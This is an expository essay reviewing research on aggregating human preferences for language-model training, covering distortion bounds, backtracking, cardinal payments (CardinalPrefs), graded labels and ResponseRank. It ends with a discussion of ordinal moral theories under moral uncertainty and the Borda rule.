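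A model that could recognize the hard prompt would avoid the problem. It could answer the easy prompts directly and write a program for the hard one, for a total of 3.

Zhao and colleagues prove that for every training method there is a case in which the best model it could have produced is better than the one it does produce by a factor of at least order √m, where m is the number of strategies. This lower bound on distortion holds even with unlimited comparisons and no labeling mistakes, provided that there are many more possible prompts than strategies or internal categories.

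The proof assigns the hidden high stakes to the prompts that the trained model handles worst. With 100 available strategies, we can divide the prompts into ten groups so that strategy 1 is best for the first group, strategy 2 for the second, and so on. With enough prompts, a random division will put nearly equal numbers from each group into each of the model's internal categories, however the model sorts the prompts. In each category, the trained model must use at least one of these ten strategies no more than 10% of the time.

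Now suppose that the prompts best suited to this neglected strategy have everything at stake. They are worth 1 if the model uses the strategy and almost nothing otherwise, while every other prompt is worth about 0.01 whatever the model does. The trained model's average value is then at most

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019.

Always using the neglected strategy would give 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, nearly six times as much. The rankings would be the same whichever group had the high stakes, so no method could determine from them which strategy to favor.

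This proof builds on voting results in which the losses come from disagreement between people. Here nobody disagrees, and the loss occurs because the model can't treat every prompt separately. The lower bound falls as the number of internal categories approaches the number of prompts.

### Does preference training discourage models from checking their work?

Zhao and colleagues argue that backtracking is a real example of a strategy that is rarely best but valuable overall. A model backtracks when it goes back to check or redo an earlier step. This helps if the step was wrong, and otherwise only makes the answer longer. They used Gemini 2.0 Pro, a Google model, to classify the backtracking in answers by DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 to ten problems, and the vast majority served no purpose.

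To test whether annotators would penalize backtracking, the researchers took 50 questions from each of two benchmarks, MATH and LiveBench. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote ten answers to each question. The researchers removed the wrong answers, paired a correct answer that backtracked with one that didn't, and asked Gemini 2.0 Pro which was better. They prompted it with either standard annotator instructions or a short request to pick the better response.

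The main test compared the longest answer with backtracking to the shortest one without it, which could simply have measured a preference for brevity. A second test therefore used the shortest answer of each kind. The table gives the share of choices for the answer without backtracking, followed by the share for the answer with it:

| Benchmark | Instructions | Against the longest backtracking answer | Against the shortest backtracking answer |
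|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | standard | 52% to 41% | 56% to 44% |
| LiveBench | short | 70% to 30% | 70% to 30% |
| MATH | standard | 78% to 22% | 72% to 28% |
| MATH | short | 94% to 6% | 78% to 22% |

With about 50 pairs per row, chance could easily explain the LiveBench results under standard instructions, but not the MATH results. The second test reduces the effect of length without removing it, since the shortest answer that backtracks may still be longer than the shortest one that doesn't. The answers were also generated with a setting that makes a model's wording unusually random, so the answers that backtracked may have been harder to follow.

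The experiment used one AI annotator and no human annotators, and the researchers did not train a model on the preferences. The results are therefore evidence about that annotator's preferences, and only indirect evidence about how preference training affects a model.

The annotator wasn't necessarily making a mistake, since when two answers are correct, the one without a detour may well be better for the reader. The harm comes from adding up such judgments without counting how much is gained when backtracking corrects a wrong answer. The experiment excluded those cases by keeping only correct answers.

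As a rough calculation, suppose annotators always prefer a right answer to a wrong one, and choose the backtracking answer 22% of the time when both are right, as on MATH with standard instructions. If backtracking turned a wrong answer into a right one on 10% of prompts and never did the reverse, it would win only 30% of comparisons. Preference training would then discourage backtracking, even though it made the model right 10 percentage points more often. Backtracking would have to correct wrong answers on about 36% of prompts to win half its comparisons.

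Developers can avoid this in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. They can give every correct answer a reward of 1, which sets a common unit by stipulation. Zhao and colleagues are more concerned with tasks such as planning a trip or researching a topic, where people have to judge the result. Developers could tell annotators not to penalize backtracking, but only if they already knew it was useful.

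### When mistakes reveal the stakes

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem and the √m result both assume that annotators never contradict themselves. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that a developer can do much better when annotators make mistakes according to a known link function. Their method compares an output with a fixed reference output many times, then inverts the link function to convert the win rate into a difference in reward. If the link is never too flat, as with the logistic curve over a limited range of rewards, this recovers the rewards up to a constant. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then find a nearly optimal model.

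For a chatbot, this could mean using one reference answer for each prompt. The constants would then differ between prompts, but they don't affect the ranking of models.

Suppose the medical correction is worth 5 units of log-odds and each improvement in style is worth 0.01, which keeps the original ratio of 500 to 1. People would choose the accurate medical answer 99.3% of the time, and the answer with better style 50.25% of the time. A hundred comparisons of each pair would normally show that the medical correction outweighs both improvements in style.

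*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) warns that recovering magnitudes from noise in this way depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

Wang and colleagues make the first of these limits precise. Even if a developer knows that the link function is one of two candidates, the comparisons may not determine which model is best. Suppose 99% of choices favor model A's answer to one prompt, and 80% favor model B's answer to each of two others. Under the logistic link, the gaps in value total 4.60 for A and 2.77 for B, so A is better. If the win rate instead rises linearly with the difference in value, the gaps are 0.49 for A and 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60 for B, so B is better.

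The noise also has to be the same size on every prompt. Otherwise, prompts that annotators judge more reliably will look like prompts that matter more, just as careful users look like users who care more.

Zhao and colleagues' second theorem shows that comparisons may not reveal which prompts matter most, even when the pattern of mistakes is known and uniform. The theorem assumes that an answer's chance of winning is its share of the two answers' combined utility, so an answer with utility 0.9 beats one with utility 0.1 in 90% of comparisons. But an answer with utility 0.009 beats one with utility 0.001 just as often. Win rates determine the ratios of utilities within each prompt but not the prompt's overall scale, so the prompts with the highest stakes can again be the ones where the trained model is weakest.

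The worst-case loss is now of order m. With 100 strategies, it can be proportional to 100 instead of 10, even though the training method has more information. The loss can be larger because the second theorem allows some prompts to be worth almost nothing, while the √m result holds even when each prompt's utilities add up to 1, which limits how much the stakes can vary.

The positive result and this negative one can both use the Bradley-Terry model, but the first assumes that value corresponds to log-strength and the second that it corresponds to strength. If value corresponds to strength, the comparisons leave an unknown factor for each prompt, which can reverse the ranking of models. Taking logarithms turns that factor into an added constant, which can't reverse the ranking. The same win rates therefore determine every trade-off between prompts under the first assumption and none under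 the second, and no number of comparisons can show which assumption is right.

| Assumption about annotators | Changes to one prompt's utilities that comparisons can't detect | Do comparisons settle trade-offs between prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| They never make mistakes | any increasing function | no |
| Chance of winning is the share of utility | a positive multiple | no |
| Logistic link, same noise on every prompt | an added constant | yes |
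| Logistic link, unknown noise on each prompt | a positive multiple plus a constant | no |

Even in the favorable case, the training method has to preserve the prompts' relative weights. GRPO would discard them by rescaling each prompt's rewards separately.

### Comparisons that cross prompts

Annotators could also compare answers to different prompts. Sun and colleagues recommend this because such answers tend to differ more in quality, which makes the better one easier to recognize. In one of their examples, annotators correctly label 67.5% of pairs of answers to the same prompt. By their formula, the figure would rise to 72.5% for answers to different prompts if average quality varied as much between prompts as quality varies among answers to the same prompt.

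These comparisons directly concern levels, while the choice between models depends on differences. Sometimes they also show which of two differences is larger. If both versions of a poem rank above the dangerous medical advice and below the accurate advice, the medical gap must be larger, provided that all four answers are on one scale of value. But annotators may instead judge how well each answer meets the standard for its own prompt. A developer's preferences between models can't settle where the poems should rank, because adding a constant to the value of every medical answer could change the poems' rank without changing which model is better.

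It would be more direct to ask the developer which matters more, for example the medical correction or both improvements in style. The reply is still ordinal, but it settles the trade-off. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank* that, under reasonable assumptions, ranking comparisons by strength of preference can identify utilities on an interval scale. Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility result therefore depends on comparing answers one prompt at a time. A complete ranking of models, including models that choose their answers at random, would determine the rewards up to one common factor and a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect how answers to that prompt compare. Such a ranking would be hard to collect. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that a labeler might need weeks to decide between GPT-4o and Grok 3.

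As an easier change, Zhao and colleagues propose that annotators declare a tie unless one answer is significantly better. In the example with three strategies, checking each step would never lose if differences below 0.25 counted as ties. This works only if "significantly better" means the same amount on every prompt, so the annotators would supply the common unit themselves. Zhao and colleagues expect the change to help only with a narrow set of problems, where a coarse idea of success is enough.

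They consider collecting a small amount of cardinal data more promising. In an existing voting method with m candidates, each voter reports a number of utilities that grows only with the square of log m, and the loss stays within a constant factor however large m is. For a language model, the corresponding reports would have to measure an answer's worth on the same scale for every prompt.

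## Can people be asked directly how much better one answer is?

If comparisons can't show how much is at stake, developers could ask people for magnitudes. Most have avoided this because they feared that the replies would be noisy, inconsistent between people and tiring to give, as Whitfill and Slocum note. There are several ways to collect magnitudes, and each needs an assumption to make its numbers cardinal:

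| What people provide | What makes it cardinal |
|---|---|
| The most they would pay for the better answer | a dollar is worth the same whatever it buys and whoever pays it |
| A graded label, such as "slightly better" | each grade covers the same range of differences on every prompt |
| A separate rating of each answer | all steps on the rating scale are equally large |
| The time they take to choose | people choose faster when the difference is larger |
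| How many of them agree | people agree more when the difference is larger |
| Choices between lotteries | people value a lottery at the average value of its prizes |

Grades, response times and agreement directly provide only a ranking of the differences between answers, but this is much more informative than a ranking of the answers themselves. For answers A, B and C, scores of 0, 4 and 10 give the same ranking as scores of 0, 6 and 10. If someone says the step from B to C is larger than the step from A to B, only the first set fits, because B must be less than halfway from A to C. Comparing B with an answer exactly halfway between A and C, then with answers at the quarter points, would narrow its position further.

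### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum hired five labelers and collected more than 25,000 judgments, which they released as a dataset called CardinalPrefs. The pairs of answers came from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. For each pair, a labeler chose the better answer and stated the most they would happily pay to get it instead of the other. The labelers estimated that this took 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better answer.

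The amounts look sensible in the two published examples. The figure was 6.34 for a proper answer to a question about data structures over one that read only "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error. It was 0.13 for a more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family" when both answers were accurate.

Training then fits rewards to the payments by minimizing the sum, over all pairs, of

(reward of better answer − reward of worse answer − payment)².

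CDPO, a version of DPO, does the same but replaces the rewards with the language model's log-ratios. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, given payments for every pair of answers to every prompt, fitting rewards this way and maximizing their average always finds the best available model. Comparisons alone can't guarantee this.

The proof assumes that every extra dollar adds the same utility, so an improvement worth $5 matters as much as five improvements worth $1 each. This is a reasonable approximation for small sums, because spending $5 hardly changes what the next dollar is worth to most people.

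A more serious problem is that nobody paid. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in experimental economics which found that stated and real payments don't differ greatly. Doubling every payment would double every reward and leave the ranking of models unchanged, but people may exaggerate more on some subjects than others. A labeler who doesn't have to pay might name a generous sum for correcting medical advice, because it seems the right thing to say, and a realistic one for a smoother sentence. It is also unclear what the labeler is buying, since a stranger asked the question and the labeler may have no use for either answer.

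A rich labeler may also name larger sums than a poor one for the same improvements, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's payments by their standard deviation. They justify this by the theorem that multiplying all rewards by a positive constant changes nothing. But the theorem holds only if the constant is the same for all prompts. Their method uses a different constant for each labeler, and the labelers judged different pairs.

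Suppose one labeler judges only medical answers and names payments of $50 and $150, while another judges only style and names $0.50 and $1.50. Their standard deviations are $50 and $0.50, and dividing by these turns both sets of payments into 1 and 3. This removes the difference in stakes, much as GRPO does. The division is safer if developers assign prompts to labelers at random. With thousands of judgments each, the labelers would then face nearly the same mix of stakes, and differences in their standard deviations would mostly reflect wealth or how they use numbers.

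Whitfill and Slocum suggest that future work use choices between lotteries, which would avoid money. A researcher could offer a developer a choice between a spelling correction for certain and a medical correction with probability p. If the corrections are worth 0.2 and 100, the developer should be indifferent at p = 0.002, which gives the ratio of the two values. However, few people have a clear sense of what a 1-in-500 chance is worth, and no consistent utilities fit the preferences in Allais's example.

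### Do the payments refute Bradley-Terry?

Whitfill and Slocum treat the fact that the payments didn't follow a logistic distribution as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. But the model assumes that the noise in comparisons is logistic, not that the true differences between answers are.

Suppose the two answers in every pair in a dataset differ by exactly 1.10 log-odds units. The Bradley-Terry model could then be perfectly correct, with the better answer winning 75% of the time in every pair. Payments that accurately reflected these differences would all be the same, so their distribution would be a single spike.

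A proper test would collect many choices on each pair and check whether the payments rise in proportion to the log-odds. The CardinalPrefs training data can't be used for this test because only one labeler judged each pair. On a small separate set, the labelers agreed with one another about 67% of the time.

Whitfill and Slocum also report that CDPO's squared error in predicting held-out payments was 56% smaller than DPO's. This doesn't show that the amounts are informative, since CDPO trains on payments and could do better just by learning their average size. Training another model on the same payments in shuffled order would have been a useful control.

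### Does training on payments produce better models?

The strongest evidence for the payments comes from the three-prompt experiment, in which DPO matched the labelers' overall preference between two models in 83.3% of 401 cases and CDPO matched it in 90.3%. The methods disagreed in only 48 cases. The published percentages imply that the labeler agreed with CDPO in 32 of these and with DPO in 4, and that the other 12 were ties, which counted as successes for both.

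This suggests that payments contain information about stakes that comparisons miss. But the same labelers gave both the payments and the overall verdicts, so some may have reached their verdicts by adding up the prices they had just named. The difference may also be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers piloted several designs and expanded this one after seeing promising results.

The next test was full training with simulated preferences. A reward model's scores served as the true values. CDPO learned from the exact difference in score for each pair, while DPO learned only which score was higher. CDPO's gain in average reward over the starting model was about 50% larger than DPO's. It also did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. Accurate magnitudes can therefore make up for much less data, but this experiment doesn't show whether people can supply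 them.

The last experiment trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, on the real payments. For pairs kept out of training, the table shows how often training raised the probability of the labeler's preferred answer more than that of the other answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated how important the difference between the two answers was in each pair and sorted the pairs by whether that difference was one of substance or style. The last row gives win rates against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark.

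| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by Claude's rating of importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

DPO did much better than CDPO on style, as expected if labelers pay little for style and CDPO trades it for improvements that matter more. But CDPO's gains elsewhere are small, and neither method did much better than guessing overall. When the answers differed in substance, both methods favored the worse one more than half the time.

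The results also depended heavily on β, the weight of the KL penalty. At β = 0.01, CDPO's accuracy on all pairs was 65% and DPO's was 50%, while at β = 0.25 both scored 34%. The most encouraging result is that CDPO was ahead on the payment-weighted measure at all three tested values of β. On three benchmarks of knowledge, truthfulness and reasoning, the methods scored within half a point of each other.

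### From grades to distances

Choosing between "slightly better" and "much better" is easier than naming a price, but developers still have to turn the grades into numbers. Meta did this with margins for Llama 2. Other developers multiply a pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3 depending on the grade, or treat the grades as win rates, such as 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, instead estimate the boundaries between grades from the data. If d is the difference between two answers' rewards and t is the lower boundary of a grade, the chance that the first answer gets that grade or a higher one is

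1 / (1 + e^(−(d − t))).

Suppose the boundaries for "slightly better", "better" and "much better" are 0.5, 2 and 4. An answer that leads by 2 units will then be labeled "slightly better" 32% of the time, "better" 38% and "much better" 12%. In the remaining 18% of cases, the annotator will call it a tie or prefer the other answer.

This is the Bradley-Terry model with more than one boundary between grades, and logistic noise still sets the scale's unit. The grades help most when annotators all prefer the same answer. An answer with a typo and an answer with a dangerous error may both lose every comparison with their corrected versions, but annotators can call the first correction "slightly better" and the second "much better". This works only if they grade by how much each correction matters and use the same boundaries on every prompt.

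The researchers trained reward models from three language models on two datasets and tested them on two benchmarks. Their best version had the highest average score among six methods in 7 of the 12 combinations. On 448 held-out pairs, it predicted the exact grade out of seven 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. Reward models trained with hand-set numbers reached at most 16.1% and 48.7%, even after the researchers fitted boundaries to those models' scores.

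Afsharrad and colleagues also claim that their method makes errors 87% less severe than standard Bradley-Terry training. When the standard reward model scored a worse answer higher, the gap averaged 3.83 points, compared with 0.50 for their model. But the two models' scores have different units. Dividing all of the standard model's scores by 7.6 would give it the same average error without changing any ranking.

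The new method's rewards are small partly because its penalty on large boundaries also limits the rewards. Afsharrad and colleagues add the penalty to keep the boundaries finite. They prove that once the rewards and boundaries fit every grade in the training data, multiplying them all by a factor greater than 1 always improves the fit. The number of errors doesn't depend on the unit, so its fall from 433 to 282 is a real improvement.

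In another test, they randomly moved every grade in the training data up or down one level, except where the scale ended. The average score on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, barely changed, from 84.3% to 84.6%. They interpret this as robustness to badly calibrated annotators. The result also means that the benchmark reveals little about distances, since it counts only how many pairs a reward model ranks correctly.

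### Rating each answer separately

Annotators can also rate each answer on its own, for example from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected ratings and graded comparisons for the same prompts and answers, which allowed a fair test of the two formats. They trained reward models based on Llama 3.1 70B and measured their accuracy on RewardBench:

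| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, ignoring grades | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, with grades as margins | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, with the loss multiplied by the grade | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then comparisons with the loss multiplied by the grade | 93.7% |

Multiplying the loss by the grade has much the same effect as including a pair in the data one, two or three times. With this weighting, a model trained on comparisons scored almost as well as one trained on ratings, and a model trained on both scored higher than either. Extrapolating the change in the model's parameters then raised the best score to 94.1%.

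Rating each answer separately and grading how much better one is complement each other because ratings are coarse. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Overall, though, the grades had a correlation of 0.90 with the differences in ratings. This is some evidence that people can report magnitudes consistently.

Individual annotators agreed much less. Their raw grades scored 0.489 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and large disagreements count more than small ones. The score rose to 0.878 after Wang and colleagues removed much of the disagreement by keeping only the three most similar grades for each pair and dropping pairs with widely spread or near-zero results.

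The grades also made little difference when Wang and colleagues used the comparisons to train a language model with DPO. Its Arena-Hard score was 52.8 without the grades, and 52.6 or 52.9 with them, depending on the method. The margins of error were nearly 3 points.

Unlike Bradley-Terry scores, ratings provide levels, so a developer can discard every answer predicted to score below 3. But they measure how well an answer serves its prompt, not how much the prompt matters, so a perfectly helpful limerick and perfectly helpful medical advice both get a 4.

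### Using strength signals only for ranking

People also give clues to the strength of a preference without stating it, such as by choosing quickly. These clues are hard to convert into distances because some annotators are slower than others and some texts take longer to read. ResponseRank, the method that Kaufmann and colleagues propose, therefore uses strength signals only to rank comparisons, and only within groups where the signal should mean the same thing. It has four steps:

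1. Divide the comparisons into groups, such as all those by one annotator.
2. Rank the comparisons in each group from the strongest preference to the weakest, for example by putting the fastest choice first.
3. Add an imaginary comparison with a reward gap of zero at the bottom.
4. Train the reward model to make the observed rankings as probable as possible.

The model assumes that each place in a ranking goes to one of the remaining comparisons, with probability proportional to e^gap. If a group has only one comparison, it is ranked only against the imaginary one, and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

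An annotator who takes twice as long over every choice doesn't distort the results, because the ranking within that annotator's group stays the same. It also doesn't matter whether a one-second choice reflects a preference twice as strong as a two-second choice or only slightly stronger. The distances still depend on the formula for ranking, but not on the raw response times.

On artificial data, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons to match the Bradley-Terry model. Kaufmann and colleagues also tested the distances by correlating the true size of the difference between two items with the predicted size. The correlation doesn't depend on the unit, so it avoids the problem with the 87% figure. ResponseRank scored higher than Bradley-Terry, but computing the correlation exactly requires true utilities, which real preference data don't include.

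They then used MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations for each pair of chatbot answers. Ranking comparisons by how many annotators agreed raised accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry. Ranking them by whether annotators had called the preference "slight" or "clear" added only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Response time did poorly, perhaps because the recorded time included explaining choices and answering other questions.

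The researchers also trained with random strength rankings, a kind of control that the CardinalPrefs experiments lacked. Even random rankings improved accuracy on held-out MultiPref pairs, apparently because the ranking task reduces overfitting. They didn't help on RewardBench 2, so the gain from agreement on that benchmark probably reflects real information about strength.

Agreement worked best in this test. But agreement and response time, like win rates, reflect how obvious a difference is rather than how much it matters. ResponseRank can't correct for this, because its groups control only for things like differences between annotators. Within a group, an obvious spelling correction could still rank above a less obvious medical correction that matters more.

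### How many magnitudes are enough?

Magnitudes take effort to collect, so it would help if a few were enough. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) studies elections in which the organizer knows every voter's full ranking and can also ask for the value of a few options. If each voter gives values for their top λ out of m options, choosing the option with the highest total of these values guarantees a distortion of at most 1 + (m − 1)/λ. With 1,024 options and 100 questions per voter, this limit is about 11.

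A better method uses the ranking to decide which values to ask for:

1. Ask for the value of the voter's favorite option.
2. Find the last option in the ranking that is worth at least about half as much. Each question about the middle of the remaining range halves it, so ten questions are enough for 1,024 options.
3. Do the same for about a quarter, an eighth and so on.
4. Give every option between two of these boundaries the lower boundary's value, count options below the last boundary as zero, and pick the option with the highest total.

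For 1,024 options, ten boundaries take about 100 questions per voter and limit the distortion to 3.8. In general, for m options, the number of questions grows with the square of log m, while the distortion stays below 4. This saves a lot of work when there are many options, but with as few as 16, the square of log₂ m is also 16, so the organizer might as well ask for every value.

Far fewer questions can't give the same guarantee, at least for methods that don't use randomness. *Beyond the worst case* proves that the number of questions per voter must grow at least in proportion to log m to keep distortion below a fixed limit. If each voter answers a fixed number λ of questions, distortion grows at least in proportion to m^(1/λ), according to *Don't Roll the Dice, Ask Twice* (2022). With two questions per voter, it therefore grows at least in proportion to the square root of m.

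The method by Amanatidis and colleagues also requires all voters to report values on a scale with the same zero and unit. They show that voters could instead answer easier questions, such as whether one option is at least twice as good as another. But ratios can't be used to compare the size of different voters' values, so this version assumes that each voter's values add up to 1, which would hide differences in how much voters have at stake.

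For language models, Zhao and colleagues treat the prompts as the voters. The guarantee then requires magnitudes for every prompt, because the stakes on one prompt do not determine the stakes on another. A chatbot will get prompts for which nobody has reported a magnitude, so a reward model would have to predict their stakes from similar prompts. Zhao and colleagues leave open how to design and calibrate these reports.

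The reports don't have to be precise. Amanatidis and colleagues note that their guarantees still hold, with a higher limit, if every reported value is within a constant factor of the truth. For example, if reported values were up to three times too high or too low, the option with the highest reported total would have at least a ninth of the best option's true total. Such reports would be accurate enough to show that a medical correction worth 100 outweighs two improvements in style worth 0.2 each. Grades such as "much better" can't guarantee this accuracy, because the same grade could mean 10 or 10,000.

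## How can moral theories that only rank options be weighed together?

Developers can ask annotators who have only ranked some answers how far apart those answers are, but a moral theory may contain nothing beyond its ranking. This is a problem for anyone facing moral uncertainty, which is doubt about which moral principles are right rather than about the facts. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows what the money would do in each case, but not how strong her duties to distant strangers are.

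### Averaging over theories

One proposal is to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts and maximize expected choiceworthiness. For each option, Alice would multiply its choiceworthiness on each theory by her credence in that theory (how strongly she believes it) and add up the results. She would then choose the option with the highest total.

Suppose Alice has 60% credence in a theory that values the meal at 5 and the nets at 4, and 40% in one that values the meal at 1 and the nets at 4. These values come from Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022). The meal's expected choiceworthiness is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, and the nets' is 4. Alice should buy the nets, although she thinks the meal is more likely to be right, because she would lose more by wrongly choosing the meal than by wrongly choosing the nets.

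This calculation requires the theories' units to be comparable. It also requires each theory to have an interval scale, which a theory that only ranks options doesn't have.

MacAskill and colleagues suggest Kant's ethics as an example of a theory that only ranks options. On Kant's view, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need. But they don't think it makes sense to ask whether the gap between murder and lying is larger than the gap between lying and failing to help.

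Agreeing on a common range wouldn't solve this. Suppose someone has equal credence in Kant's theory and a rival, and both scales run from 0 to 10. Murder gets 0 on both. Failing to help gets 10 on Kant's scale and 5 on the rival's, for an average of 7.5. Lying gets 10 on the rival's scale, but Kant's theory only ranks it between murder and failing to help, so 9 and 1 would both fit. Lying averages 9.5 with the 9 and ranks above failing to help, but averages 5.5 with the 1 and ranks below it.

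### Do a theory's verdicts on risk supply the distances?

If a theory ranks gambles as well as sure outcomes, and its ranking satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, it has an interval scale. For example, in one form of utilitarianism, saving one person for certain is exactly as choiceworthy as an even chance of saving two people or nobody. The step from saving nobody to saving one is therefore as large as the step from saving one to saving two.

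Some theories, such as those that judge an act only by its actual consequences, don't rank gambles at all. Others break the axioms. A theory designed to fit common moral intuitions may endorse the preferences in Allais's example. MacAskill and colleagues think Kant's theory breaks continuity, so that no gamble between failing to help and murder is exactly as choiceworthy as lying.

But a theory can violate continuity and still have magnitudes. If any chance of committing murder were worse than lying for certain, then the gap between murder and lying would be larger than any multiple of the gap between lying and failing to help. Tarsney's *Vive la Différence?* describes theories of this kind, which score options on two dimensions and use the second only to break ties on the first. They have no ordinary interval scale, but they do contain information about the size of the gaps between options.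 Kant's theory may therefore be a poor example of a merely ordinal theory, which ranks options without any information about the distances between them.

In *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Carr doubts that anyone should believe a merely ordinal theory. Suppose the options are to donate $5,000 to a malaria charity, donate $4,999, or bomb a school. A merely ordinal theory could rank them in that order, but it couldn't imply that the bombing is much worse than either donation, which Carr calls absurd. The example is a good reason to expect any credible theory to include some information about how much better one option is than another. It doesn't show that the theory has a precise interval scale, so many of these differences may still be unspecified.

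### Following the most probable theory

My Favourite Theory is the rule that people should do whatever the theory they find most probable permits. Under this rule, Alice would buy the meal. The obvious objection is that only one unit is at stake on the theory that favors the meal, but three are at stake on the theory that favors the nets. Gustafsson points out that this objection requires comparing units across theories. If such comparisons are meaningless, the objection fails, and it may seem that only the theories' probabilities are left to consider.

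That last step is the weak one, because a theory without magnitudes still ranks all the options, and My Favourite Theory ignores every option below the top one. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent but knows that an acquittal will cause a deadly riot. A retrial would lead to a later acquittal with a much lower risk of rioting.

| Theory | Credence | Ranking, best first |
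|---|---|---|
| A form of utilitarianism | 35% | guilty, retrial, innocent |
| A form of common-sense morality | 34% | retrial, innocent, guilty |
| A deontological theory | 31% | innocent, retrial, guilty |

The judge should convict under My Favourite Theory. But a retrial seems better, since it is almost as likely as convicting to be the best option and is certain to be at least second best. Convicting is the worst option on theories with a combined credence of 65%.

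My Favourite Theory's recommendations also depend on how people divide up theories. If someone has 9% credence in each of ten versions of one theory and 10% in a rival, the rival is the favorite, even if all ten versions oppose what the rival recommends. Gustafsson doesn't think this is a serious objection, because when a theory needs an arbitrary detail to complete it, each version may deserve less credence.

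My Favourite Option avoids this problem by choosing the option most likely to be right. It adds up the credence of all the theories that rank an option first, so dividing a theory into versions doesn't change the result. The rule is attractive because it minimizes the chance of acting wrongly. But the judge would still convict under it, because it also counts only each theory's top option.

Gustafsson once defended My Favourite Theory but now rejects it for a different reason. Suppose Alice has 50% credence in each of two theories and knows that a new argument will soon raise her credence in one of them to 60%. She will then choose between a risky option and a safe one. The risky option is worth 5 and the safe one 4 according to the newly favored theory, while they are worth 1 and 4 according to the other. Whichever theory gains credence, My Favourite Theory will require her to take the risky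 option.

If the first theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will favor it, so this plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The expected value is the same if the second theory is true. Always taking the safe option would give 4 on either theory. My Favourite Theory therefore leads Alice to a plan that is worse according to both theories, and we can show this without comparing the theories' units.

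Gustafsson extends the argument to My Favourite Option and the Borda rule, which make the same choices in this case. But the figures 3.4 and 4 are expected values, so the argument applies only to theories with an interval scale. It is a strong reason not to ignore magnitudes when a theory has them, but it doesn't count against using the Borda rule for theories that have none.

### Counting ranks

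MacAskill and colleagues propose treating theories as voters whose votes are weighted by credence, and choosing by Borda count. In the judge's case, a retrial scores 0.35 × 1 + 0.34 × 2 + 0.31 × 1 = 1.34, an acquittal 0.96 and a conviction 0.70. Their case for Borda has three main premises:

1. When theories only rank options, the choice should depend on the whole of each ranking and on the credence in each theory.
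2. Raising the credence in a theory should never make the choice worse according to that theory. They call this Updating Consistency.
3. If, for every pair of options, each is equally likely to be the better one, then all the options are equally appropriate. They call this Cancellation.

The first premise rules out My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option. The second rules out Condorcet methods, which choose any option that beats every other one head to head. MacAskill and colleagues show how one such method fails with the case of a commander who must take aid through enemy territory. The commander can bomb a hospital as a distraction (A), bomb an ammunition factory (B), go in moderately armed (C) or go in heavily armed (D). A new argument then raises the commander's credence in the last theory:

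| Theory | Credence before | Credence after | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 5/16 | 5/20 | A, B, C, D |
| Partialist consequentialism | 3/16 | 3/20 | D, A, B, C |
| Mild non-consequentialism | 3/16 | 3/20 | D, A, C, B |
| Moderate non-consequentialism | 4/16 | 4/20 | B, C, D, A |
| Thoroughgoing non-consequentialism | 1/16 | 5/20 | C, D, B, A |

The Simpson-Kramer method chooses the option whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest. Before the change in credence, it chooses D, whose worst defeat is 10 to 6. Afterward, it chooses B, whose worst defeat is 11 to 9, even though the theory that gained credence ranks D above B. The Borda rule moves from A, which that theory ranks last, to D, which it ranks second.

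Updating Consistency favors scoring rules, which give each rank a fixed number of points. Among these, Cancellation selects the Borda rule. Suppose someone has equal credence in the rankings A > B > C and C > B > A. Cancellation requires a three-way tie, and scores of 2, 1 and 0 produce one. With scores of 3, 2 and 0, B would win 2 to 1.5, and with scores of 3, 1 and 0, it would lose 1 to 1.5. Cancellation therefore requires treating B as exactly halfway between A and C.

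MacAskill and colleagues defend Cancellation by arguing that someone who should be neutral about risk when theories have magnitudes should also be neutral when they don't. But risk neutrality only means judging an option by the average of its possible values, which gives no reason to place the middle option halfway between the options ranked above and below it.

### Splitting an option in two

Dividing a moral option into versions can change which option wins a Borda count, just as adding a paraphrase of one answer did in the earlier example with 100 users. Suppose someone has 60% credence in a theory that ranks A above B and 40% in one that ranks B above A. A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Now suppose B is divided into two versions, B and B′. The first theory ranks the options A, B, B′, and the second ranks them B, B′, A. A scores 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and B scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, so B wins.

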